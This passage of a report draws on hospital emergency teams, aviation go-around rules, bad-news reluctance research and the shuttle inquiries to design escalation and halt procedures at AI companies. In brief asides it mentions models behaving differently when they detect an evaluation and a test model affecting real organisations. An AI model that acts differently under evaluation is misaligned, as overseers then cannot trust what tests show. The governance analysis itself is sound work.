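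*Baseline hospital performance and the impact of medical emergency teams* (Chen, Flabouris and colleagues, 2009), a later analysis of the same data, found that team hospitals improved more if they had started with more bad outcomes. The worst of them went from 19.8 events per 1,000 admissions to 12.4. Some of this improvement may be due to chance, because the starting figures covered only two months and an unusually bad two months tends to be followed by better ones. Cardiac arrests showed the same pattern in hospitals without the teams.

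### Why ward staff did not call

Buist and colleagues describe a death at Dandenong in 2001 that helps explain the missing calls. A previously healthy 47-year-old man had low blood pressure and a fast pulse for 14 hours after chest surgery. The nurses recorded the abnormal readings and contacted a junior doctor, who came promptly and started treatment. Four junior doctors worried about him, and each passed the problem to the next shift or to a more senior colleague. They knew he met the criteria, but nobody called the team, and staff later said he had looked "too well".

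The staff attended to the patient through the usual chain of command, and the activity around the bed reassured them. Similarly, the email assistant's team might ask a friendly security engineer to take a quick look and believe it had dealt with the risk, even though the case never reached the review body.

Dandenong responded with training for doctors, feedback on missed calls, and liaison nurses who could refer a patient when ward staff were unsure. Between 2000 and 2005, calls rose by 46% and cardiac arrests fell from 2.4 to 0.66 per 1,000 admissions. But there was no comparison hospital, and the training also encouraged appropriate orders not to resuscitate, which would by themselves reduce recorded arrests.

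Longer preparation may help too. *Effect of the medical emergency team on long-term mortality following major surgery* reports 48.7 calls per 1,000 patients at a hospital that had prepared for a year, 5.6 times the rate in MERIT. But patients recovering from major surgery are probably sicker than the average admission, so preparation may explain only part of the gap.

### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

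Kaiser Permanente Northern California, which owns 21 hospitals, began using a computer model instead of relying on ward staff to detect when a patient had crossed a limit. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes how the model recalculated each patient's risk every hour from laboratory tests, vital signs and other records. The model produced an alert when the patient's chance of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours reached 8%.

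Specially trained nurses working remotely received the alerts, and ward staff never saw them. A remote nurse checked the patient's chart and contacted a rapid response nurse at the hospital, who assessed the patient and contacted the physician. The remote nurse then checked that staff completed the agreed steps. Rapid response nurses were on duty day and night and had no regular patients, so responding to an alert didn't take time from their other work.

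More than nine in ten patients right at the 8% risk threshold would not have deteriorated in the next 12 hours. If ward nurses had received those alerts directly, they might soon have learned to ignore them. The remote nurses could handle the false alarms because checking alerts was their job, and the system produced only about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

Escobar compared patients who reached the alert threshold in hospitals already running the system with patients who would have reached it in hospitals not yet running it. Within 30 days of reaching that threshold, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for differences such as age and severity of illness, the risk of death was 16% lower in the first group (95% confidence interval 10% to 22%). Escobar estimated that the programme avoided three deaths per 1,000 eligible patients, including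 those who never triggered an alert.

Kaiser introduced the system at 19 hospitals one after another between August 2016 and February 2019. The three with the most expected deaths and emergency transfers went first, in random order, and managers scheduled the other 16 around geography and the availability of setup teams. The study was not a randomised trial, and Kaiser had neither the technical means nor the internal approval to randomise individual patients.

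The lower mortality could therefore reflect other improvements in care, although the analysis adjusted for trends over time. Escobar found no clear change in treatment that would explain it and could not rule out a broad change in hospital culture. Mortality among patients who did not trigger an alert stayed about the same, which makes a general improvement in care a less likely explanation and suggests that the programme did not draw staff away from other patients.

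The model's sensitivity was 49%, so it missed about half of the cases. A less sensitive detector can still get more patients seen if people act on it more reliably. Suppose, to use invented figures, that a hospital's written criteria identify 80% of deteriorating patients but staff call the team for only 30% of those. The team then sees 24% of deteriorating patients. If remote nurses follow up 95% of the patients identified by a model with 49% sensitivity, the team sees about 47%.

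### Newer scores

A simple score can be more accurate than a more sophisticated one. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* compared six scores across 362,926 patient encounters. A machine learning model called eCART was the most accurate, but NEWS, which a nurse can calculate by hand, was more accurate than the other two AI scores. At their high-risk thresholds, the median warning time was 11 hours for eCART, 8 hours for NEWS, and one hour for the EDI, one of the weaker AI scores.

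*A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* (February 2026) notes that NEWS2, the successor to NEWS and the standard score in NHS England, produces many false positives.

Stanford Hospital tried to make the EDI more useful by changing what happened after an alert. In the design described in *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, the system alerts a patient's nurse and physician together and instructs them to hold a short structured meeting and complete a checklist. Stanford's validation study had found 20% precision and 20% recall at the threshold the hospital chose, so about four in five alerts were false and the score missed about four in five of the patients it was meant to detect. Alerting two people makes it harder for either to assume that the other is responding, but it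 doesn't help the patients the score misses.

### When pilots must abandon a landing

Airlines have a similar written trigger, called the stabilised-approach rule. By a set height, typically 1,000 feet in cloud or 500 feet in clear weather, a landing aircraft must be on the right path, at the right speed, set up to land and not descending too fast. If it is outside any of these limits below that height, most airlines require the crew to climb away and try again, which pilots call a go-around.

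Flight crews rarely follow the rule to go around when an approach is unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), the final report of a Flight Safety Foundation study, reports that 3.5% to 4% of approaches are unstable and that only about 3% of those end in a go-around. Pilots ignore the rule even though they are highly trained, their instruments show most of the relevant facts, and they would be in the crash.

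The project surveyed 2,340 pilots to find out why. If a pilot had recently both gone around and landed from an unstable approach, the project randomly assigned which event the pilot would describe. This made it less likely that differences between the two sets of accounts simply reflected two types of pilot.

The clearest difference was in how dangerous the situation had seemed. Pilots in this group who described a go-around rated the risk of the instability at 4.2 on a six-point scale, while those who described a landing rated it at 2.4. They differed little in fatigue, company pressure to land, or confidence in performing a go-around. Discipline also seemed to matter little, since 50% of those describing a go-around and 45% of those describing a landing said their company reprimanded pilots for continuing unstable approaches.

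Prompts from colleagues may have mattered more. In the survey as a whole, 56% of pilots who described a go-around remembered someone prompting the crew to go around, compared with 13% of those who described landing. But colleagues are more likely to speak up when an approach looks bad, so this doesn't prove that prompting works. Pilots who went around also reported more wind shear and poor visibility, and all these accounts rely on memory.

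Many of the pilots who had landed thought the limits were unrealistic, and they had a point. Most unstable approaches end in a normal landing, and pilots reported that about one in ten go-arounds had a potentially hazardous outcome. Perfect compliance with a badly set limit could therefore add risk. Blajev and Curtis recommend removing criteria that catch only very low-risk approaches and letting crews agree on limited exceptions before they descend. For example, a crew landing on a long, dry runway might agree to allow ten seconds to touch down instead of seven, so that they would not be inventing an excuse in the last few seconds.

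Managers often didn't know how bad compliance was. Of the 128 surveyed, only 32% said they knew the industry's rate. Estimates of that rate averaged 20%, and estimates of their own airline's rate averaged 34%. The rule usually required a go-around after an approach broke one limit, but many airlines' monitoring systems reported only approaches that broke more than one, so crews could break the rule without appearing in the reports that managers read.

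A couple of airlines told the project, off the record, that their compliance was close to 100%. If so, a written rule can achieve much more than 3% compliance, but other airlines can't copy them without knowing what they did. Blajev and Curtis suggest that automatic cockpit warnings could be the most effective remedy. They also favour calls that one pilot must make on every approach, so that crews never have to take silence as a sign that all is well. Both ideas are reasonable given the survey results, but the project did not test either.

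Unstable approaches were still a problem in 2026, when the UK Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Notice SN-2026/008* warned of a worrying trend. According to AIN's *Go-Arounds Are Normal and Expected Outcome* (2026), the trend appeared in mandatory incident reports and airlines' safety data. The regulator found that continuing an unstable approach made an adverse event 80 to 100 times more likely. It called the practice "insidious" because crews and airlines can take each uneventful landing as evidence that they had enough margin. Blajev and Curtis compare this gradual acceptance of rule-breaking to what happened before the Challenger and Columbia space shuttle disasters.

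### Alert fatigue

Automatic notices work even when someone forgets the criteria, but people may stop paying attention if they receive too many. Doctors who order drugs by computer see alerts about allergies, doses and dangerous combinations, and can usually dismiss them. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2020), Poly, Islam and colleagues reviewed 23 studies and found that doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of these alerts.

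Reviewers judged many of the overrides appropriate, with the share ranging from 29% to 100% across the studies. For allergy alerts it was at least 63%, while for alerts about drug combinations it ranged from 0% to 95%. A high override rate can therefore mean careless doctors, a bad alert or both, and a hospital has to examine a sample of cases to find out which.

Some hospitals have tried to remove unimportant alerts before doctors see them. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* studied primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals, where alerts about drug combinations had been screened this way. Doctors accepted 40% of the 24,849 alerts. Reviewers examined 496 overrides by the doctors who overrode alerts most often and judged 68% appropriate. The rest exposed patients to risks such as dangerously low blood pressure, so overrides still needed to be checked even after screening.

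By comparison, doctors at a large teaching hospital accepted only about 12% of 38,409 alerts about very severe drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. The two settings differ too much for the comparison to prove that screening works. But a single combination of blood-thinning drugs caused half of the second hospital's alerts, so improving one rule could have greatly reduced the number that doctors saw.

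That hospital also had pharmacists review some of the overrides. They recommended a change in 3.2% of the cases they reviewed, and the doctors, who had already dismissed the computer's warning, accepted 79% of those recommendations. That is about one change for every 40 reviews. Whether the reviews are worthwhile depends on how serious the errors are.

Poly and colleagues recommend ranking alerts by potential harm and explaining why each one appeared. They also advise caution with "hard stops", which prevent a doctor from simply dismissing an alert. A hard stop on a false alarm could delay treatment a patient needs.

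### Three designs compared

The studies cover three ways of getting from a criterion to a referral.

| Design | Example | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written criterion alone | Emergency teams in MERIT | Staff called the team for 30% of qualifying patients who later went to intensive care | The figure leaves out qualifying patients who never went to intensive care |
| Written criterion alone | Go-around rule | Crews went around in about 3% of unstable approaches | Many of the approaches carried little risk |
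| Criterion plus automatic notice | Drug-safety alerts | Doctors overrode 46% to 96% | Many overrides were appropriate |
| Criterion plus a second person who must act | Kaiser's remote nurses | Risk of death after an alert was 16% lower | Not randomised, and Kaiser changed several things at once |

The percentages in the table measure different things, so they can't be used to rank the designs. Two other hospital studies that Escobar discusses allow a closer comparison. In one, Bedoya and colleagues automated the NEWS score and showed alerts to ward staff. Nurses largely ignored the alerts, and neither deaths nor intensive care admissions fell. This supports the idea that Kaiser's nurses contributed something that an alert alone would not have.

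By contrast, the other study found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions, although patients went home sooner. In this randomised trial, Kollef and colleagues sent automatic alerts to a second group of people, a rapid response team. The trial was much smaller than Kaiser's study, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but its randomised design was stronger. Kaiser's benefit may have come from its remote nurses following each case to the end, from the training, or from having response nurses with no other patients.

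The evidence that a written criterion is not enough is much stronger than the evidence for any particular remedy. Adding a second person who has time to act is the most promising remedy, but nobody has isolated its effect.

### How far the results apply to AI

Dangerous AI deployments are probably much rarer than deteriorating patients, which makes a similar trial very hard to run. The invented developer makes 400 changes a year, 8 of which need review. If it compared a trigger that catches 60% of dangerous changes with one that catches 80%, it would need about 80 dangerous changes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Collecting that many would take 20 years.

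Measuring compliance is much easier. Suppose 80 of the 400 changes meet a written criterion, such as being able to send messages without a person's approval. If teams refer 30% of those changes under a written rule and 60% when software also notifies a reviewer, a trial would need about 42 qualifying changes in each group to detect the difference. The developer could finish it in a little over a year. The trial would measure whether people followed the trigger, but not whether the trigger prevented harm.

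Measurements are also less settled in AI. Doctors broadly agree on how to measure blood pressure, but AI developers still disagree about which tests indicate danger, and some models behave differently when they detect signs of an evaluation. Pilots disputed limits on speed and height even though their instruments could measure both precisely, so product teams will probably dispute AI thresholds at least as much. Factual criteria, such as whether a product can send email, should transfer to AI better than capability scores.

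Feedback on AI deployments is also slower. A ward nurse may learn within hours that a patient needed help, and a pilot knows within about a minute whether the landing went well, but a harmful AI feature may cause no visible trouble for months, or cause harm that nobody traces back to it. The Civil Aviation Authority's warning about uneventful landings therefore applies even more strongly to launches that skipped review, because a first month without visible problems is weak evidence that the risk was low.

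AI companies usually have more time to decide than flight crews do. A crew at 500 feet has to choose almost immediately, whereas a product team can normally wait a day for a reviewer to read its case, which makes it easier to involve a second person. Alert fatigue should also be less of a problem for intake forms, because a product manager might fill in a few a year while a doctor may see many alerts in a shift. For engineers who watch automated monitoring of AI models, the situation is much closer to the doctor's.

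Commercial pressure could make compliance worse in AI than in hospitals or aviation. A nurse usually has no financial reason to avoid calling a team, and pilots in the survey gave company pressure little weight in their decisions. Developers preparing a major AI launch may have months of work, a publicly announced date and their own bonuses at stake. They can also redesign or redescribe the product so that it falls just short of triggering a review.

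An AI company can hold a release until a reviewer has responded, whereas a hospital can't pause a patient's illness and an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. For most product launches, the company can safely keep the old version running for another day, so a hard stop would usually do much less harm than one that blocks a doctor from prescribing an urgent drug.

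## Why staff hold back concerns, and what accident inquiries found

Ward staff and pilots often failed to act even when a written criterion required it. Discretionary escalation has no such criterion, so it depends on someone deciding to speak up. Psychologists have run experiments on this decision since 1970, and inquiries into two space shuttle accidents traced how engineers' warnings failed to reach the people in charge.

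### Experiments on passing on bad news

Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named the reluctance to pass on bad news the MUM effect, for keeping "mum about undesirable messages". *Media Selection for the Delivery of Good and Bad News* (Head, Griffin and Bateman, 1984) describes their 1970 experiment. Each of 36 participants heard that someone outside the room should phone home for either good or bad news. When that person, who was working with the experimenters, came in, 35 of the 36 mentioned the message. When the news was good, 82% also said so, but only 26% did when it was bad, even after the person asked whether they knew anything else about the call.

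In a 1972 follow-up, everyone passed on good news to the person it concerned, but only half passed on bad news. When a neutral third party came in instead, 85% explained the call and said whether the news was good or bad. People seem to hold back mainly from the person the news will hurt. An engineer worried about the email assistant might discuss it with another team but say nothing to the product manager whose launch would slip. A contact outside the product team would probably hear more, although nobody in the experiments was risking a career.

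Later experiments have repeated the basic result. In *On the Hesitation to Share Bad News* (Dibble, 2008), 165 people took part in live conversations about a phony test, and those with a low score to report waited longer before speaking. In a second experiment with 114 people, delay and reluctance rose steadily as the score fell. The effect also appeared outside the laboratory in *Reluctance to transmit bad news when the recipient is unknown*, for which researchers pretended to lose postcards on public transport in five European cities. When the message was important, people returned fewer of the cards with bad news, except in Madrid.

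Researchers disagree about why people hold back bad news. Dibble's 2008 review found that most of the evidence fitted a fear of looking bad. But in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, Dibble (2017) asked 309 students to imagine telling a close friend about an exam result. Their reluctance averaged 5.44 out of 7 for a fail and 2.27 for a pass, and fear of upsetting the friend predicted it much better than fear of blame. The study measured only what students said they would feel, and Dibble called for a meta-analysis to compare such results with measures of what people do. The cause matters when designing reporting channels, because an anonymous hotline can protect an engineer from blame but does less for one who doesn't want to spoil a friend's launch.

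A clear duty may help with both. Head and colleagues told students playing middle managers to pass budget decisions on to their subordinates. The students delivered bad news in person more often than by phone or memo. This suggests that people who know they must pass on bad news don't always choose the most distant way of doing it. It doesn't show that a duty overcomes reluctance, because the students had no choice about whether to deliver the news.

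### Optimistic reports from software projects

Project managers have more to lose than the students did. *The Pitfalls of Project Status Reporting* (2014) draws on 14 studies by Mark Keil, Jeff Smith and their colleagues on what these managers tell executives. In one, the researchers reviewed the records of 56 experienced software project managers and found that the managers wrote biased reports 60% of the time. The bias was more than twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so over 40% of the reports made a project look better than it was.

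In one study, managers were more likely to report optimistically when an executive had more power over their careers. They also said they would be less truthful about a project that someone senior had repeatedly championed. In another study, employees were less likely to report a problem if they felt responsible for it or thought there was still time to fix it. These findings could easily apply to an AI launch that a chief executive has already announced.

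Smith, Keil and Depledge (2001), in *Keeping Mum as the Project Goes Under*, tested people's reluctance to report bad news in an experiment that varied how much damage a failed project would do and how much wrongdoing it involved. Petter, Randolph and colleagues (2016), in *The Trouble with Troubled Projects*, repeated the experiment almost exactly. They confirmed that people who think someone should report bad news feel more responsible for reporting it themselves, though only inside the organisation. But people who felt more responsible were more reluctant to tell someone in their own chain of command, whereas the original study found the opposite. A company therefore shouldn't count on conscientious staff going to their managers.

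Closer auditing can make reports less honest. *The Dynamics of IT Project Status Reporting* (Keil, Smith and colleagues, 2014) found that some teams saw auditors' scrutiny as unfair and responded with defensive reporting. The auditors took this as a sign of deception or incompetence and looked harder, which made the teams more defensive. An AI company that audits its intake forms could cause the same reaction if it punished every wrong answer. Choosing forms at random might help, since no team would have reason to feel singled out.

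Executives may also ignore bad news when they get it. In case studies of failed projects, Keil, Smith and their colleagues found that staff had tried to warn people with the power to change course. Their experiments suggest that decision-makers are more likely to ignore someone who has no official role in reporting problems, such as an engineer outside the safety team. Executives may also ignore people who do have such a role. Some auditors told the researchers that executives had played down their warnings, and OpenAI discounted its expert testers' doubts about the GPT-4o update in April 2025.

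### What employees believe about speaking up

Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 full-time employees in industries such as finance, consulting and pharmaceuticals. Of these, 34 had at least once felt unable to tell their bosses about an issue they thought was important. About half said they were generally comfortable speaking up, 23% said they were not, and the rest could raise concerns only with certain people or on certain subjects.

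People most often stayed silent because they feared getting a bad label, such as "troublemaker", and damaging relationships as a result. The concerns they most often held back were about the performance or competence of a colleague or boss, which 37.5% mentioned, while 35% mentioned problems with how the organisation worked. A safety concern about a launch can easily sound like a complaint about both.

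The interviews are better evidence of why employees keep quiet than of how often they do. The employees were volunteers from part-time MBA classes, and the interviewers asked them to recall times they had kept quiet, so someone who did so once in ten years counts the same as someone who does so every week.

Detert and Edmondson (2011), in *Implicit Voice Theories*, studied the assumptions behind this silence. They began with interviews at a large corporation and went on to develop survey measures of five common beliefs. *Implicit voice theories* (2012), a blogger's summary, lists them, and each has an obvious equivalent in a launch review:

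- The boss will take criticism of a project personally (the product manager designed the email feature).
- You need solid data or a solution before speaking up (the engineer has only a suspicion).
- You shouldn't go over your boss's head (the safety team reports to someone else).
- You shouldn't embarrass your boss in front of others (the launch meeting has 20 people in it).
- Speaking up will damage your career.

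The beliefs helped predict silence even after Detert and Edmondson accounted for other explanations. Ragan's *5 reasons employees keep their mouths shut* quotes their observation that people sometimes experience the reluctance as "a sense of inappropriateness" rather than intense fear. Someone who feels that way may never think of using a hotline, because they don't think they are hiding anything. The beliefs may also be hard to change. In *Exploring Implicit Voice Theories at Work*, Glassenberg (2012) found them generally stable even after prompts meant to make people feel angry or afraid.

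Managers have some influence over whether staff raise concerns. In a laboratory experiment and two surveys, Morrison, See and Pan found that employees who felt powerless were more likely to stay silent, according to NYU Stern's *Why Employees Often Don’t Speak Up*. IEDP's *Why Don’t Employees Speak-Up?* adds that this link was much weaker when employees thought their supervisor was open to input.

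In a meta-analysis, *Distinguishing Voice and Silence at Work*, Sherf, Parke and Isaakyan (2021) found that speaking up was more closely tied to believing that it would have an effect, and silence to feeling unsafe. If that is right, the company has to show staff that earlier concerns changed something, as well as protect them from retaliation.

### Challenger and the managers who were never told

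The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Cold weather had stiffened the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and hot gas escaped through one of the joints. The Rogers Commission, which President Reagan appointed to investigate, reconstructed a conference call held the night before the launch.

Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching if the O-rings were colder than 53°F, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. The forecast was far below that. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, asked, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" He later explained that the company was in effect proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch.

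Thiokol's managers then asked for a break to talk privately. A senior vice-president told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and the company changed its recommendation. Roger Boisjoly, one of the engineers, testified that NASA normally expected a contractor to prove that a flight was safe, but that night the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it was unsafe.

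They couldn't, partly because their charts concentrated on flights with O-ring damage, which had occurred in both warm and cold weather. The commission added the undamaged flights and found damage on all four flights at 63°F or below but on only three of the 20 at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage is about 1 in 300. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because the commission could choose where to divide the flights after the accident. But the engineers still had a much stronger case than they managed to make in one evening.

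The objection never reached the officials who made the final decision. Jesse Moore, who headed the shuttle programme in Washington, and Arnold Aldrich, the programme manager in Houston, didn't know that Thiokol had first advised against launching or that its engineers still objected. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, told the commission that the situation violated no launch criterion and needed no waiver. It had met no fixed trigger for escalation, and the managers who could have passed the matter up thought they had settled it.

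NASA had a formal trigger for the O-rings. After serious damage on a flight in 1985, Mulloy's office placed a launch constraint on them, which required someone to resolve the problem or formally waive the constraint before each flight. Mulloy waived it for six flights in a row. Moore and Aldrich didn't know about the constraint or the waivers, and the commission criticised NASA for having no system that required all levels of management to consider them. An AI company could avoid this by automatically sending every waiver to someone above the person who granted it.

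### Columbia and the missing images

On 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit its left wing. The shuttle broke up on its return after 16 days in orbit, killing seven people. During the flight, engineers tried to get the military to photograph the wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) counted three separate requests, none of which succeeded.

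Linda Ham, who chaired the mission's management team, asked other managers whether anyone had a requirement for the images. None said they did, and the effort to get them ended. The engineers assessing the damage wanted the images, but had asked through their own engineering department instead of the mission's chain of command, so managers treated the request as less urgent than it was. Without images, the engineers couldn't show that the damage was serious, and managers took the lack of proof as a reason not to get images. The board noted that the engineers had to prove the situation was unsafe, just as Thiokol's engineers had.

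Rodney Rocha, one of the engineers, drafted an email calling the decision wrong and "bordering on irresponsible". It reminded colleagues of the NASA safety posters that said, "If it's not safe, say so." Rocha showed the draft to a colleague but never sent it, and later said that he hadn't wanted to jump the chain of command. Despite the posters, he acted on one of the beliefs that Detert and Edmondson later described.

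The images might have helped save the crew. At the board's request, NASA studied whether another shuttle could have rescued them, and judged it challenging but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight. The engineers were asking only for information, not for anyone to stop the mission. AI staff could be in the same position if they suspect a problem but lack the authority to order the test that would confirm it. Letting any engineer order one extra test of the email assistant, with hostile messages in its inbox, would take little effort, and the engineer wouldn't have to convince anyone first.

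### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave the best-known explanation of the Challenger disaster in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed safety rules, although many people had assumed they knowingly broke them to keep to the schedule. When O-ring damage first appeared in 1981, engineers analysed this departure from the design and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Each successful flight made that judgement look sounder, and engineers compared the next, slightly worse damage with the last case instead of the original design. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

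The Columbia board found a similar history. The design requirements didn't allow debris from the tank to hit the shuttle, yet foam had come off on more than 80% of the 79 missions with usable pictures. Managers had come to see the foam loss as a maintenance problem. Vaughan worked with the board's staff on the report, so the board's agreement isn't fully independent support for the theory.

Charles Perrow, another sociologist who studied accidents, objected that Vaughan explained the accident by culture rather than power. He argued that the engineers had not come to accept the danger. Six months before the accident, Boisjoly warned in a memo that the joint could cause a catastrophe and loss of life, and the night before the launch, the engineers opposed it. Their managers overruled them during a call with an important customer. On this view, explaining the accident as normalization attributes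 to everyone a decision that particular people made.

Perrow seems right about the night before the Challenger launch, but Vaughan seems more persuasive about the preceding five years, when Thiokol's engineers themselves helped justify one flight after another. When they finally objected, their position was weaker because they had to explain why a risk they had accepted before was now too great.

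The two explanations call for different remedies. A company can counter normalization by having newcomers compare each system with its original safety assessment instead of the previous version. This would help with practices like the UK AI Security Institute's use of live internet access in hacking tests, which was standard until a model affected real organisations. If the problem is power, newcomers' reviews won't help much, and the company has to change who can stop a launch.

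### Staff who raise concerns at AI companies

Research on technology workers finds much the same obstacles. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with people whose job was to bring ethics into product development. They struggled to get attention in companies organised around launches, and their concerns were hard to express in the metrics those companies used to set goals. Frequent reorganisations also cut them off from the colleagues they relied on. Raising a problem therefore became a personal risk, especially for people from marginalised backgrounds.

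*It's about power* (Widder, Zhen and colleagues, 2023) drew on 115 survey responses and 21 interviews with software engineers. Even relatively powerful engineers often couldn't resolve their concerns, and some held back because of money or their immigration status. Both studies relied on people willing to talk to researchers, and neither focused on severe risks from frontier models, so they can't show how often safety researchers at OpenAI or Anthropic stay silent.

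Both companies have formal reporting channels, mainly for suspected breaches of their policies. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy also promised anonymous reporting to the Responsible Scaling Officer, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board for complaints about the officer. The route to the board matters because a complaint about the officer would be of little use if it went no further than the officer.

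Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, distinguishes channels that only let staff report a concern from those that require someone to resolve it. The report proposes safeguards for a hypothetical US government project to build very advanced AI, but many of its ideas would suit a company. One model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for differing professional opinions. A three-person panel, ideally from outside the employee's chain of command, reviews the disagreement, and the employee can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse also suggests letting a surrogate argue the case so the employee can stay anonymous, since fear of retaliation has often put people off using such channels.

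Unlike a hotline for violations, a resolution process could consider the engineer's doubts about the email assistant. It would also give the engineer an answer, which would be some reason to think that speaking up has an effect.

California's SB 53 prohibits frontier developers from retaliating against certain employees who report a violation of the law or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Employees need only reasonable cause to believe what they report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share reports with officers and directors at least quarterly.

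The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so the product engineer probably wouldn't qualify. Leaked email is also unlikely to count as a catastrophic risk. The protection covers reports to the state Attorney General, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to outside evaluators such as METR. Other whistleblower laws may apply, but the engineer would need a lawyer to find out.

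### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 concerned contact with outside evaluators. The *Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that the company had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later named as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026), OpenAI told the newspaper that they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". On 9 October OpenAI called this a breach of trust and said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

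The researchers dispute this. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report, gives their side. OpenAI told Korbak it fired him for the way he had communicated with METR, which it had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said the company gave him no further details. According to the three researchers' open letter, Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable and had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

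The two accounts could both be partly true, since someone can break a rule on sensitive information while doing safety work in good faith, and a company can enforce a real rule more strictly against people who have become inconvenient. To assess them, an outsider would need to know what the researchers shared, what the rule said, and how OpenAI had treated similar cases. OpenAI hasn't said what information was involved. Two weeks later, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Amid Dispute Over Outside Audits* (2026) still described the matter as a dispute over how staff can work with outside evaluators.

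The effect on other employees is the same whoever is right. Project managers in Keil and Smith's research were less willing to expose a failing project when they didn't trust their supervisor, and people who had seen a messenger punished had reason to fear the same treatment. OpenAI could reduce the damage by publishing its rule for working with evaluators, with examples of what staff may share and a named person who can approve doubtful cases within a day. This would take very little work if the rule was as clear as the company says.

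### Letting any employee start a short halt

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes giving even junior technical staff the authority to stop a training run at once if they suspect an extreme and imminent danger. A designated senior contact would have to carry out the instruction. Whoever asked for the halt might then have to justify it in writing within an hour. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people, up to the board.

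The idea comes from other industries. Construction and manufacturing firms often have stop-work programmes that let employees refuse dangerous work. Toyota's assembly workers can pull a cord when they see a defect. This calls a team leader, and the line stops only if the leader can't fix the problem before the car reaches the next station, as Jeffrey Liker describes in *The Toyota Way* (2004). OpenAI's 30-minute rule for monitoring alerts works in a similar way.

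One worry is that people would halt runs too often. If 200 people with access to a 90-day training run each stopped it needlessly for an hour once a year, the run would lose about 49 hours, or 2.3% of its time. By comparison, OpenAI's monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it watches. More time would be lost if a large run took hours to restart, but a company could limit that by having staff first cut off the model's access to tools or the internet.

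Sabotage is a more serious problem, because someone could repeatedly stop a run while pretending to be concerned. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests an alternative in which staff can only request a pause and a risk team must quickly review the request, though this might be too slow in an emergency. For a company worried about sabotage, it would probably be enough to record who started each halt and suspend the power to halt runs for anyone who clearly abused it.

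Staff seem much more likely to underuse the power to stop a run. Ward staff in the MERIT trial and pilots on unstable approaches had explicit authority to act and usually didn't use it. An engineer who stops an expensive run on a suspicion faces most of the same pressures, as well as the belief that people need solid data before speaking up. Nobody appears to have published figures on how often staff at an AI company use this power.

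For a halt of an hour or two, requiring a senior person's signature to restart work seems better than letting it resume automatically. If work resumes unless a senior person extends the halt, the junior engineer has one hour to prove that something is wrong, which is the position Thiokol's engineers were in. Requiring a signature makes someone with authority take responsibility for going ahead. It takes a senior manager a few minutes if the concern is trivial, and it ensures that the concern reaches someone who can act on it. Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal has elements of both approaches, since longer pauses need senior approval but technical teams must also present a safety case before training resumes.

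Product launches are easier to delay than training runs, because a one-day delay usually wastes no computing power. The engineer worried about the email assistant could trigger a 24-hour hold that automatically sent the case to the review body. A similar hold might have helped before Challenger, since the engineers objected to launching in unusual cold, not to the flight itself.

A company can also hold drills. The US government's CRITIC system sends urgent intelligence warnings to the president. Such warnings had taken 9.5 hours on average, and within a year the system brought that below an hour. The State Department runs regular exercises in which staff try to deliver a simulated warning in under ten minutes. An AI company could similarly have a randomly chosen junior employee stop a real but unimportant run. If nobody used the power to stop a run outside drills for a year, managers could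 at least rule out a broken procedure or lack of awareness as the cause.
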